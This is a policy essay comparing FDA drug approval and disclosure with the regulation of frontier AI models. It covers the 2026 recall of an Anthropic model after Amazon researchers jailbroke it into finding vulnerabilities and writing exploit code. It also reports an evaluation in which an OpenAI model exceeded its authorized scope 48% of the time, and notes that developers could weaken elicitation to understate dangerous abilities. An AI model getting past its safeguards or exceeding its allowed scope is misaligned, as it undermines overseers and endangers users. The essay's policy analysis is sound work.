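# Where the drug-dossier model breaks down for frontier AI evaluation

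## How a drug dossier and its public summary work

A drug dossier is the file of evidence that a company gives a government regulator when it applies to sell a new medicine. The file is enormous, and most of it stays confidential. If the regulator approves the drug, it releases a shorter public summary of the evidence and the decision. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company that runs the trials and applies for approval is called the sponsor, whether or not it discovered the drug.

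Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect and remove medicines only after they were on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. FDA did not have to publish its own reviews online until 2007.

Several people have proposed a similar arrangement for the most capable AI models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" at a 2023 congressional hearing, and companies and campaign groups have drafted their own licensing proposals. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complained that the comparison had so far relied mostly on vague metaphor. A more precise comparison requires looking at what the FDA does with a drug.

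### One drug, from trial plan to decision

Suppose a company develops a pill for heart failure. Once the animal tests look good enough, it files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal results, the plan for the first human trials, and a description of how the company makes the pill. FDA has 30 days to object, and it can halt a trial later with an order called a clinical hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), FDA does not reveal that an IND exists unless its existence is already public.

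The sponsor then runs and pays for the trials. Phase I looks for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. Carpenter and Ezell say FDA sees results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though with less precision. These trials account for most of the system's cost, and the agency's decision costs little by comparison.

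If the results hold up, the sponsor files a new drug application (NDA), which is the dossier itself. *Content and format of an NDA*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations), lists what the application must contain. The sponsor must report every investigation of the drug that it sponsored, plus any other relevant information it obtained from any source, including unpublished scientific papers. If it stopped a controlled trial early, it must still submit the protocol (the written plan of the trial) and a short account of the results. Without these requirements, a company could make almost any drug look good by leaving out its bad trials.

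The dossier supports its trial reports with patient-level data. For the main trials, it contains tables of each patient's data, except any tables that FDA has agreed in advance it does not need. The sponsor normally adds the individual case form for every patient, including those on placebo, who died during a trial or dropped out because of an adverse event (a harmful event during treatment, whatever caused it). The dossier also includes manufacturing data: composition, method of synthesis, process controls and batch records. FDA can also ask for samples, enough for its own laboratories to run each test in the application three times. Four months after filing, the sponsor sends a safety update.

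FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. The regulations in the eCFR set an initial review cycle of 180 days, which the agency and the sponsor can change by agreement. During that time, specialists in medicine, statistics, toxicology and manufacturing quality each examine their part of the file. The statisticians have the patient-level data, so they can rerun the sponsor's analysis and try other defensible methods to see whether the benefit still appears.

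Officials at several levels then have to sign the result. According to the FDA's internal manual *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer writes a second review explaining the disagreement. Another leader writes a review covering all the disciplines, and the division director writes one more. For some drugs, an office director makes the final decision and has to record the reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with everyone below.

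Meanwhile, inspectors visit hospitals and clinics that ran the trials. Before FDA acts, its inspection office has to report on whether the trial data are acceptable, and its manufacturing staff have to give a recommendation on the factories. If FDA is short of inspectors, it ordinarily delays the decision, even past the official deadline. But it may refuse a drug before the inspections are over if the file already has faults that would take the sponsor a year or more to fix. In rare cases it may approve a drug without the inspections, after weighing the risks and benefits to public health. In both cases, someone has to record the reason in the file.

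Under the eCFR's *Approval of an NDA and an ANDA* (an ANDA is the shorter application for a generic copy), FDA approves a drug if none of a fixed set of reasons for refusal applies. Otherwise, the sponsor gets a complete response letter, in effect a refusal that lists the deficiencies. An approval comes with an agreed label, the official text on what the drug is for, how much to take and what can go wrong. After approval, FDA can still order further studies, demand changes to the label and take the drug off the market.

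### What becomes public

The main rule on disclosure is 21 CFR 314.430 (*Applications for FDA Approval to Market a New Drug*, 2018). Disclosure under this rule depends almost entirely on when FDA sends the approval letter.

| Part of the file | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the application | Secret, unless already public | Public |
| Safety and effectiveness data | Closed, though FDA may release a selected summary for a specific pending issue if the application is already public | Summaries open at once; the full data only after certain later events, on request |
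| Trial protocols | Closed | Open, unless they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information |
| Reports of adverse reactions | Closed | Open, without the names of patients, doctors or hospitals |
| Letters between FDA and the sponsor | Closed | Open, subject to FDA's general disclosure rules |
| Manufacturing methods, quantitative formulas, production and sales figures | Closed | Closed, with narrow exceptions |

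A regulator can keep a trial protocol closed if it contains confidential commercial information, which is business information whose release would hurt the company that supplied it. The sponsor can also withhold material in the right-hand column if it shows "extraordinary circumstances."

The existence of a drug application is supposed to be confidential, but it is often public anyway. *Changes necessary to implement report recommendations* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for Science in the Public Interest, cites research that found this information was already public 97.6% of the time in 2016, mostly because companies had announced their applications in press releases or investor filings, usually within a week. The secrecy does keep FDA quiet, so until approval the public mostly hears about the evidence from the company. Ulrich and Lurie, in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025),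 know of no case in which the agency corrected a company's misrepresentation of its data during review. The main exception to FDA's silence is the advisory committee, a public meeting of outside experts where the agency may present a good deal of summary data, but most drugs never go before one.

In principle, anyone may request the full safety and effectiveness data after any of the "later events" in the table: the sponsor has given up on the application, FDA has finally refused or withdrawn approval and the appeals are over, or a generic copy has won approval or could have won it. But a sponsor whose drug FDA has turned down can avoid the first condition by saying that it is still working on the application. In that case, CSPI explains, the law does not require disclosure and FDA's policy is not to disclose.

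For drugs approved since July 1975, the regulation provides for a Summary Basis of Approval. The applicant may write the first draft, which FDA reviews and may revise, so the summary can be partly the company's own work. Congress added a further disclosure requirement in 2007. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355* (2011), FDA must post an "action package" within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, the 30 days start with the third public request.

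The action package contains the documents that FDA staff wrote during the review. FDA normally has to publish one of them, the summary review, within 48 hours of approval. The summary review has to note disagreements with the sponsor and within the review team, and how the agency resolved them. Once a scientific review is final, neither management nor the reviewer may alter it. FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publication. These rules cover approved drugs. In 2025, FDA also began releasing refusal letters, though it appears to have paused those releases (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

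### Who sees how much

The sponsor sees everything, having produced nearly all of it. The FDA sees almost as much, including individual patients' data and how the pill is made, though Carpenter and Ezell note that a sponsor may have access to some records of its late-stage trials that the regulator lacks.

Doctors get the label, which FDA must post online within 21 days of approval. They can also read the action package, but FDA and the company negotiate the label with doctors in mind.

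Outside researchers can read the action package, request protocols and adverse reaction reports, and look up results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal registry where the law requires many sponsors to post them. But about 30% of the trials that should have reported results there had not, according to internal FDA figures reported in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*.

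FDA does not routinely publish clinical study reports, which are sponsors' full accounts of individual trials. It once tried a voluntary pilot, but only one sponsor agreed to take part, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA May Scrap Clinical Study Report Disclosure For New Drug Approvals*. Some companies share patient-level data through their own websites, but FDA does not publish what they leave out. This is partly because the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold business information that the company keeps confidential and that the agency has assured it will protect. The agency's silence when it receives the file can count as such an assurance. CSPI argues that FDA could announce in advance that it will release this kind of material, except for trade secrets, but FDA does not do so.

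An outside scientist who reads that the heart failure pill cut deaths by some percentage usually cannot recompute that percentage from FDA's publications. She relies on FDA's statisticians, who were able to recompute it.

### The AI side of the comparison

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in March 2023. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model.

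An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might give a model a hundred programs with known security holes and count how many it breaks into. That count depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. A model that fails to break into a program with only a text prompt and one attempt may succeed with a command line and fifty attempts.

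Safeguards are measures in or around a model meant to stop harmful use, such as a filter that blocks requests for help growing a dangerous virus. Developers report on their evaluations and safeguards in a system card, usually at release, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A third-party evaluator is a public or private body outside the developer that tests the model or checks the developer's tests. One public evaluator is the British government's AI Security Institute (originally the AI Safety Institute).

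In the drug comparison, the developer corresponds to the sponsor and the evaluations to the trials. The system card is the closest equivalent to the public summary, except that the developer writes it.

### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, use the term "approval regulation" for systems like the one for drugs. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test something before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both the testing requirement and the regulator's decision are essential. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, made developers of certain powerful AI models report test results to the government, but officials could not use those results to block a model. The order required disclosure but had no approval gate, which is a rule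 that keeps a product off the market until a regulator has reviewed the required tests and approved it.

Carpenter and Ezell then ask what has to be true of an industry for approval regulation to work. Their first condition is an identifiable product. The FDA regulates the molecule more than the firm, and the law helps by defining categories such as "investigational new drug." A stable product also lets a regulator combine thousands of patients' experiences into one dataset, because they all took the same pill. For AI, Carpenter and Ezell ask what should count as a new unit once someone has trained a model further or built it into other software.

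A dossier system also requires an identifiable firm. Drug development is expensive and companies need patents to profit from it, so the makers of new molecules are usually well known and few enough to watch. The main AI developers are well known too, at least for now. But the company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it, and may know much less about how it works.

The paper spends the most effort on the condition that risk be measurable. An infinite number of things could in principle go wrong with a drug, but regulators know where to look. Liver damage is the standard example. Doctors can define and detect it, a large literature gives its probability and severity, and trials enroll enough people for ordinary statistics to apply. For AI, the paper borrows economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities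 on them. It adds a worse case, in which nobody has thought of the event at all. Financial regulators had a similar problem before 2008, when their stress tests of the American mortgage giants did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The regulator also has to be able to see the testing. A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves a registered IND, hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians. Even so, the system has gaps. By 2013, sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs that FDA approved in 2008. These studies came due after the sponsor already had approval, so the shortfall is weak evidence about how companies behave while FDA is still deciding.

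The last condition is that the rules can be enforced. A company would struggle to develop and sell a prescription drug in secret, partly because insurers pay only for recognized products from licensed providers, and partly because police and drug agencies pursue unauthorized production. Carpenter and Ezell think large AI training runs may be detectable through the computing power they use. They worry more about small developers and about laboratories in countries with looser rules.

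The paper acknowledges that several of these conditions are partly products of regulation, which complicates its account. Drug trials are visible largely because the law makes sponsors register them, and drug firms are legible to the FDA partly because they keep whole departments for dealing with it. So if an industry doesn't meet the conditions today, that might be a reason to do without approval regulation, or it might only mean that nobody has tried it there yet. The paper states that none of its doubts amounts to an impossibility result and points out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

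The five conditions concern whether a regulator can do its job. A reader outside the agency has a different problem, which is whether to believe a summary of a file she will never see. With drugs she has these reasons to:

- A decision hangs on the file. The sponsor cannot sell the drug until FDA says yes, so it has a strong motive to hand over what FDA asks for.
- The product is fixed. The pill in the pharmacy is the pill from the trials, and the sponsor must go back to FDA before making major changes to it.
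- FDA can check the tests, using the data on each patient and its own inspections of the trial sites.
- The regulator writes the summary, disagreements included.
- The secrets are mostly commercial, such as formulas and manufacturing methods, and a rival company would be the main one to gain from reading them.
- The evidence lasts. A good trial from ten years ago still describes the same molecule.
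- Somebody measures health outcomes, such as deaths and hospital stays, or at least a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in such as blood pressure.

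## The approval decision and what it makes companies disclose

A drug company gives FDA its file because it cannot sell the drug otherwise. Frontier developers already run evaluations and publish system cards without any such rule. According to the theory of approval regulation, a rule would also make them run tests and disclose results that a sensible developer would otherwise skip or keep to itself.

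### Why a veto produces tests and files

In an invented case, a developer is about to release a model and can first run a test that costs $5 million. The test has a 20% chance of finding a serious fault. If nobody finds the fault before release, the developer loses $10 million in refunds and bad press, and everyone else loses $200 million. For now, we assume that fixing a fault is free once it is found.

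| Whose losses count | Expected loss the test avoids | Cost of the test | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Everyone's, including the developer's | 0.2 × 210 = 42 | 5 | +37 |

Even a careful developer would skip the test, because it costs the developer 5 and saves it 2. The developer would run the test unprompted only if the chance of a fault were above 50%, but for society the test is worth running at any chance above about 2.4%. Developers have no financial reason to run tests that fall in the wide range between those two figures, even though society would benefit from them.

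A law requiring the test may not be enough once we drop the assumption that repairs are free. Suppose fixing the fault costs the developer 30, while releasing the model as it is costs it 10. The developer runs the required test at a cost of 5, finds the fault, and releases the model anyway because that costs less than the repair, so the test prevents nothing.

If the regulator can veto a release, the developer has to repair the fault or give up the release. Testing and repair cost the developer 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 on average, while society avoids an expected loss of 42. The developer will pay for the repair whenever being on the market is worth more than 30, as it nearly always is for a frontier model. This is why Carpenter and Ezell treat the testing requirement and the regulator's decision as inseparable.

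Disclosure works similarly. Suppose that admitting to a fault loses the developer customers worth 20. In a purely voluntary system, a rival that never tested has nothing to admit, so the developer that tests and discloses the fault ends up worse off. Under approval regulation, the rival also needs test results to release its model, and a firm that leaves results out of its file risks refusal.

A veto also gives the developer a reason to submit a flattering file. Drug law deals with this partly by making sponsors report every investigation, including abandoned ones. An AI developer can get a good result more easily, by putting less effort into elicitation so that the model scores low on a test of dangerous abilities.

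This arithmetic doesn't prove that approval regulation is worth having. If the review delays a useful model and its users lose 40 as a result, that loss outweighs the gain of 37. The example also assumes a known probability and size for the harm, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt anyone has those numbers for frontier AI.

Liability is another way to get the test run. The developer would test without being told to if it expected to lose more than 25 from an unfound fault, rather than 10. Making it liable for slightly more than 15 of the 200 that others lose, or about 7.5%, would be enough. But liability only works if the victims can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to pay, and neither is a safe assumption for a large cyberattack or an epidemic.

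### What the US government did in the summer of 2026

No federal statute requires approval of frontier models. The nearest thing to a federal policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a "voluntary framework" under which a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model," meaning one with advanced cyberattack and cyberdefense abilities. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," and work with officials to choose those partners.

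The 30 days therefore run up to the first limited release, and the order sets no period before public release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the arrangement has gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks.

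A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products built on the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required Anthropic to get an export license before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

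The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. To judge how much this mattered, Anthropic tested other models, as described in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

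If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker very little that was new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government never published its own analysis.

Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26, it let trusted partners use Mythos again. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

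OpenAI had a different experience with its next model, GPT-5.6. After showing the model to the government for about a month, it released a limited preview on June 26. OpenAI said that it had limited the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer or to launch with only about 20 partners. The broad launch was approved on July 8, according to Axios reporting quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

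Since then, the administration has mostly relied on promises from companies. Duball reported on September 30, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that six companies had signed a four-point plan built around audits and internal controls. At a meeting in early December, they set deadlines of December 31 for hiring external auditors and the end of January for having minimum internal standards in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

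### Whether this amounts to a gate

The action against Fable was a recall rather than an approval decision, because the model had already been on sale for three days. The government had not required any tests, although Anthropic reports that US and British officials were among those who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

The release of GPT-5.6 comes closer. OpenAI showed the government the model before release, the government asked it to hold back, and OpenAI delayed the broad launch until it had clearance. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best product. Bove, citing Politico, lists a request to pull Fable voluntarily among the demands that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is certain that OpenAI took note, which is a fairly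 safe inference about OpenAI's motives.

So by December 2026 the United States had something like a veto, without the testing requirement that is supposed to come with it. In the worked example, a developer has to add the chance of a sudden recall to the 10 it would lose from an unfound fault, which pushes it toward more testing. But it has to guess which faults officials will care about, and it may spend the money on lobbying instead.

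The episode also gives the theory of disclosure some support. To end the standoff, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic was already working closely with the government, and some of this built on that cooperation, but it offered noticeably more after two weeks without its main products. The promises were all to the government and included no new public document.

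The recall, which began with Amazon's research into another company's safeguards, may also discourage such research. If a report can lead to a model being withdrawn from everyone who uses it, some researchers will hesitate to send one, and some developers will be less eager to invite outside testing.

The arrangement is weakest, compared with drug approval, in its legal basis. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it illegal to sell a new drug without an approved application. Commerce instead relied on two provisions of export-control law, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a license because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

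Mayer Brown, a law firm, found the use of both provisions novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its code or weights (the numbers that training produces), as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power.

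Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly uses private letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. A letter that covers every foreign national in the world is much broader. Another Just Security article, on the executive order, argues that a general permitting system without a plausible statutory basis would immediately fail in court.

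A drug company can read the grounds for refusal before it designs its first trial. They include inadequate safety tests, results that show the drug is unsafe, and a lack of substantial evidence that it works. The terms are broad, and people argue about how to apply them, but they all work from the same text. Developers of frontier models have no such public text. The government's cyber benchmark is classified, and the government finished its voluntary framework in August without releasing it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

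In the Fable dispute, there was no published standard, so Anthropic learned the government's threshold only by crossing it. Anthropic's position is that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole range of dangerous abilities and which nobody had found for Fable. A published standard could have adopted or rejected that distinction.

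FDA gives its reasons in writing, whether it refuses a drug or approves it. By Anthropic's account, the June 12 letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company received the evidence verbally. The letter lifting the controls did give reasons, according to Cyber Security News (2026). It cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use. It also cited an updated assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. FDA also obtains commitments from companies, such as further studies after approval, but these are in addition to a finding that the drug is safe and effective. The letter lifting the controls, as reported, relies heavily on cooperation.

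A drug company that FDA turns down can ask for a hearing, and after a final refusal it can go to a federal appeals court. Few do, because fixing the application is usually faster, but the possibility constrains the agency. Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies. The remaining option is to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued partly on that ground. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

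### The argument over an FDA for AI

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 report by Cole Salvador, is one of the more detailed plans for an approval regime. It would cover only the largest AI projects and have two gates, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. The first gate has no close equivalent in drug law, which lets a sponsor synthesize any compound in the laboratory and imposes requirements when the sponsor wants to give it to people. The plan includes the first gate because a model can do damage without a public release, if someone steals it or the developer uses it carelessly inside the company.

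A regulator deciding whether to let training start, though, would have little basis for judging what the finished model will do. A drug sponsor that asks to start human trials already has a molecule and animal data, while a developer that asks to start training has no model yet, only smaller predecessors and a forecast. The regulator could still sensibly demand security measures and a testing plan.

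Salvador acknowledges that the deployment gate is also difficult, and lists the requirements for deployment and the reliability of model experiments among the main obstacles. The summer's events support his view, since Amazon's researchers, Anthropic and the Commerce Department were all looking at the same jailbreak and had no agreed way to decide whether it was serious.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting one. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. A regulator would need something like this before it could make approval decisions. But it would be odd for the companies seeking approval to set the passing score.

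The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, favors approving AI for specific applications. This is closer to how the FDA works, because the agency approves a drug for a stated use and weighs its risks against its benefits for the patients who would take it. A regulator can do the same for software that reads mammograms by counting the tumors it misses, but a general-purpose model has no particular use to assess it against.

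But the government's concern in June was that someone would use Fable to break into computers. A criminal doing that does not file an application, so reviewing only hospital software and hiring tools would not catch him. Nor can a hospital use a test of hacking ability to judge how well a model reads mammograms. I expect a country that wants protection from both risks to need both kinds of review.

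Others want no approval regime at all. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the law should target its harmful uses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the Fable directive as a warning that AI companies will always have to worry about old laws being applied to them in creative ways.

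The harm caused by delay is a serious objection to requiring approval. Cyber Security News reported that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that the Fable ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, so caution also reduced security in some ways. In the worked example, this loss is the 40 that cancels the gain of 37. Whether the real numbers look like this depends on how dangerous the held-back model is. Opponents of approval tend to assume that it is not very dangerous, while supporters tend to assume the opposite.

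The objection about political abuse has more direct evidence. In February 2026, the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, applied to a disfavored firm with even less process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. Nobody outside the government can settle that, because the government kept its reasons private.

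These criticisms apply most strongly to a veto without rules. They don't show that the government stays out when there is no statute, since it acted without one in June.

The free-speech objection to licensing is more fundamental. American courts are very suspicious of any rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must be able to rule promptly. In 1999, a federal appeals panel applied similar reasoning to export licenses for encryption code, though the court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing. If a model or its outputs count as speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge.

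Courts have not settled whether they count, and a service that breaks into computers is less like a book than a research paper is. If the argument succeeds, Congress could still write a licensing law, but the government would have to show why a model should be kept off the market, whereas a drug company has to show why its product should be allowed on. That would weaken the main incentive to disclose, because a developer would gain by sending less if an incomplete file left the government unable to prove its case.

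The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the informal system with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it says that officials today could, for example, secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. Anthropic similarly thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

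This would fill most of the gaps identified in the comparison with drug law. But unlike an approval requirement, a power to stop a model lets it go to market if officials do nothing. The developer in the worked example would still skip its test unless the same law required one. The Congressional Research Service lists mandatory federal testing before release as an option for Congress, and notes that a 2025 bill would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

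### Publication duties without a veto

State legislatures have instead required developers to publish information. President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the order directs his advisers to ask Congress for legislation that would override those laws. The state laws below remain in place.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments, the results and the role of third-party evaluators. They may remove trade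 secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Violations include failing to publish, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not following the developer's own framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. It resembles the other two laws but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. All three laws require reports of serious safety incidents.

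These laws can change whether running a test is worthwhile for the developer. Suppose its framework promises the test from the worked example. Skipping the test saves the developer 3 on balance, so running it is worthwhile if the expected penalty for skipping it is above 3. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits over false statements may well matter more than the fine.

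The developer also writes the framework, so it can skip a test it never promised to run without breaking its commitments, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The public then gets the developer's summary of the tests it chose to run. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice also send regulators a fuller Model Report, but the three states do not collect a dossier like the one FDA receives.

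They also do not require anyone's approval before release. A developer in California that finds the fault, decides that a repair costing 30 is too expensive, and accurately summarizes the result can release the model the same day if its own framework allows it.

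## The product under review when the model keeps changing

FDA approves a particular substance, at particular doses, for particular uses. The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes the drug substance (the active ingredient) from the drug product (the finished tablet or solution). A sponsor that wants to market the same tablet for a new disease, at a new dose or to a significantly different group of patients has to file an "efficacy supplement" to its application. Approval of a heart failure pill for adults therefore doesn't let the company market the identical pill for children.

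### How a sponsor changes an approved drug

Companies also change the pill itself or the way they make it. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70) sorts these changes by how likely they are to damage the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

| Potential for damage | What the sponsor must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | File a supplement and wait for approval | A new formulation; a change in synthesis that may affect impurities |
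| Moderate | File a supplement and wait 30 days, during which FDA can insist on prior approval | A new container that doesn't affect the drug's quality |
| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Less of an ingredient that affects only the color; replacement equipment of the same design |

The sponsor has to assess the effects of any manufacturing change before it distributes the altered drug, even if it only has to report the change in its annual report. It can make some moderate changes as soon as FDA receives the supplement, including adding or strengthening a warning on the label. Removing a warning generally requires approval first.

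The system is affordable because sponsors can show fairly cheaply that a changed pill is still the same medicine. When the formulation changes, the sponsor can often measure how much of the active ingredient gets into volunteers' blood, and how fast, instead of repeating trials on thousands of patients. If neither measure differs significantly between the two versions, they are bioequivalent. The method works because a drug's effects depend mostly on how much of the molecule reaches the place where it acts.

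Nobody has found a similar quantity for a frontier model. Two versions can get the same score on every test in the file and still behave differently in a way nobody tested.

### What can change while the name stays the same

A customer who pays for a model by name gets a bundle of parts, and a change to any of them can change the risk:

- The weights change when the developer trains a released model further.
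- The system instructions are text that the developer places ahead of every conversation to steer the model. Staff can rewrite them in minutes.
- The tools and agent software, often called a harness, determine what the model can reach and what it remembers between steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the result as the same weights with a different score.
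- The computing time per answer can go up or down with a single setting.
- Safeguards can get looser or tighter. Fable 5's got tighter when it came back from its recall with a new classifier.
- Customers can train a model further on their own data, or connect it to software that the developer has never seen.

A test result that leaves out one of these parts is easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model will exceed its authorized scope when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI ran Sol without its production safeguards, so a customer can't infer from the 48% how often the product on sale would have done the same.

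The clearest measurements of a setup's effect come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The gap was wider for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

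In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories to fit its context window. Customers can turn on both settings themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that, with both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

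The parts also interact. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which is roughly how long the model thinks. On the standard setup, going from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. On the adapted setup, the score was between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. A tester who used only one setup would not have seen that the effect of reasoning effort depends on the setup.

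Although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, hacking tests probably have the same weakness, because breaking into a computer network is also a long task in which it helps to remember what has already failed. If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on such a test, a gap of 30 points could decide whether the rule applied. The file therefore has to attach each result to both the model and its setup, and an approval has to cover that combination.

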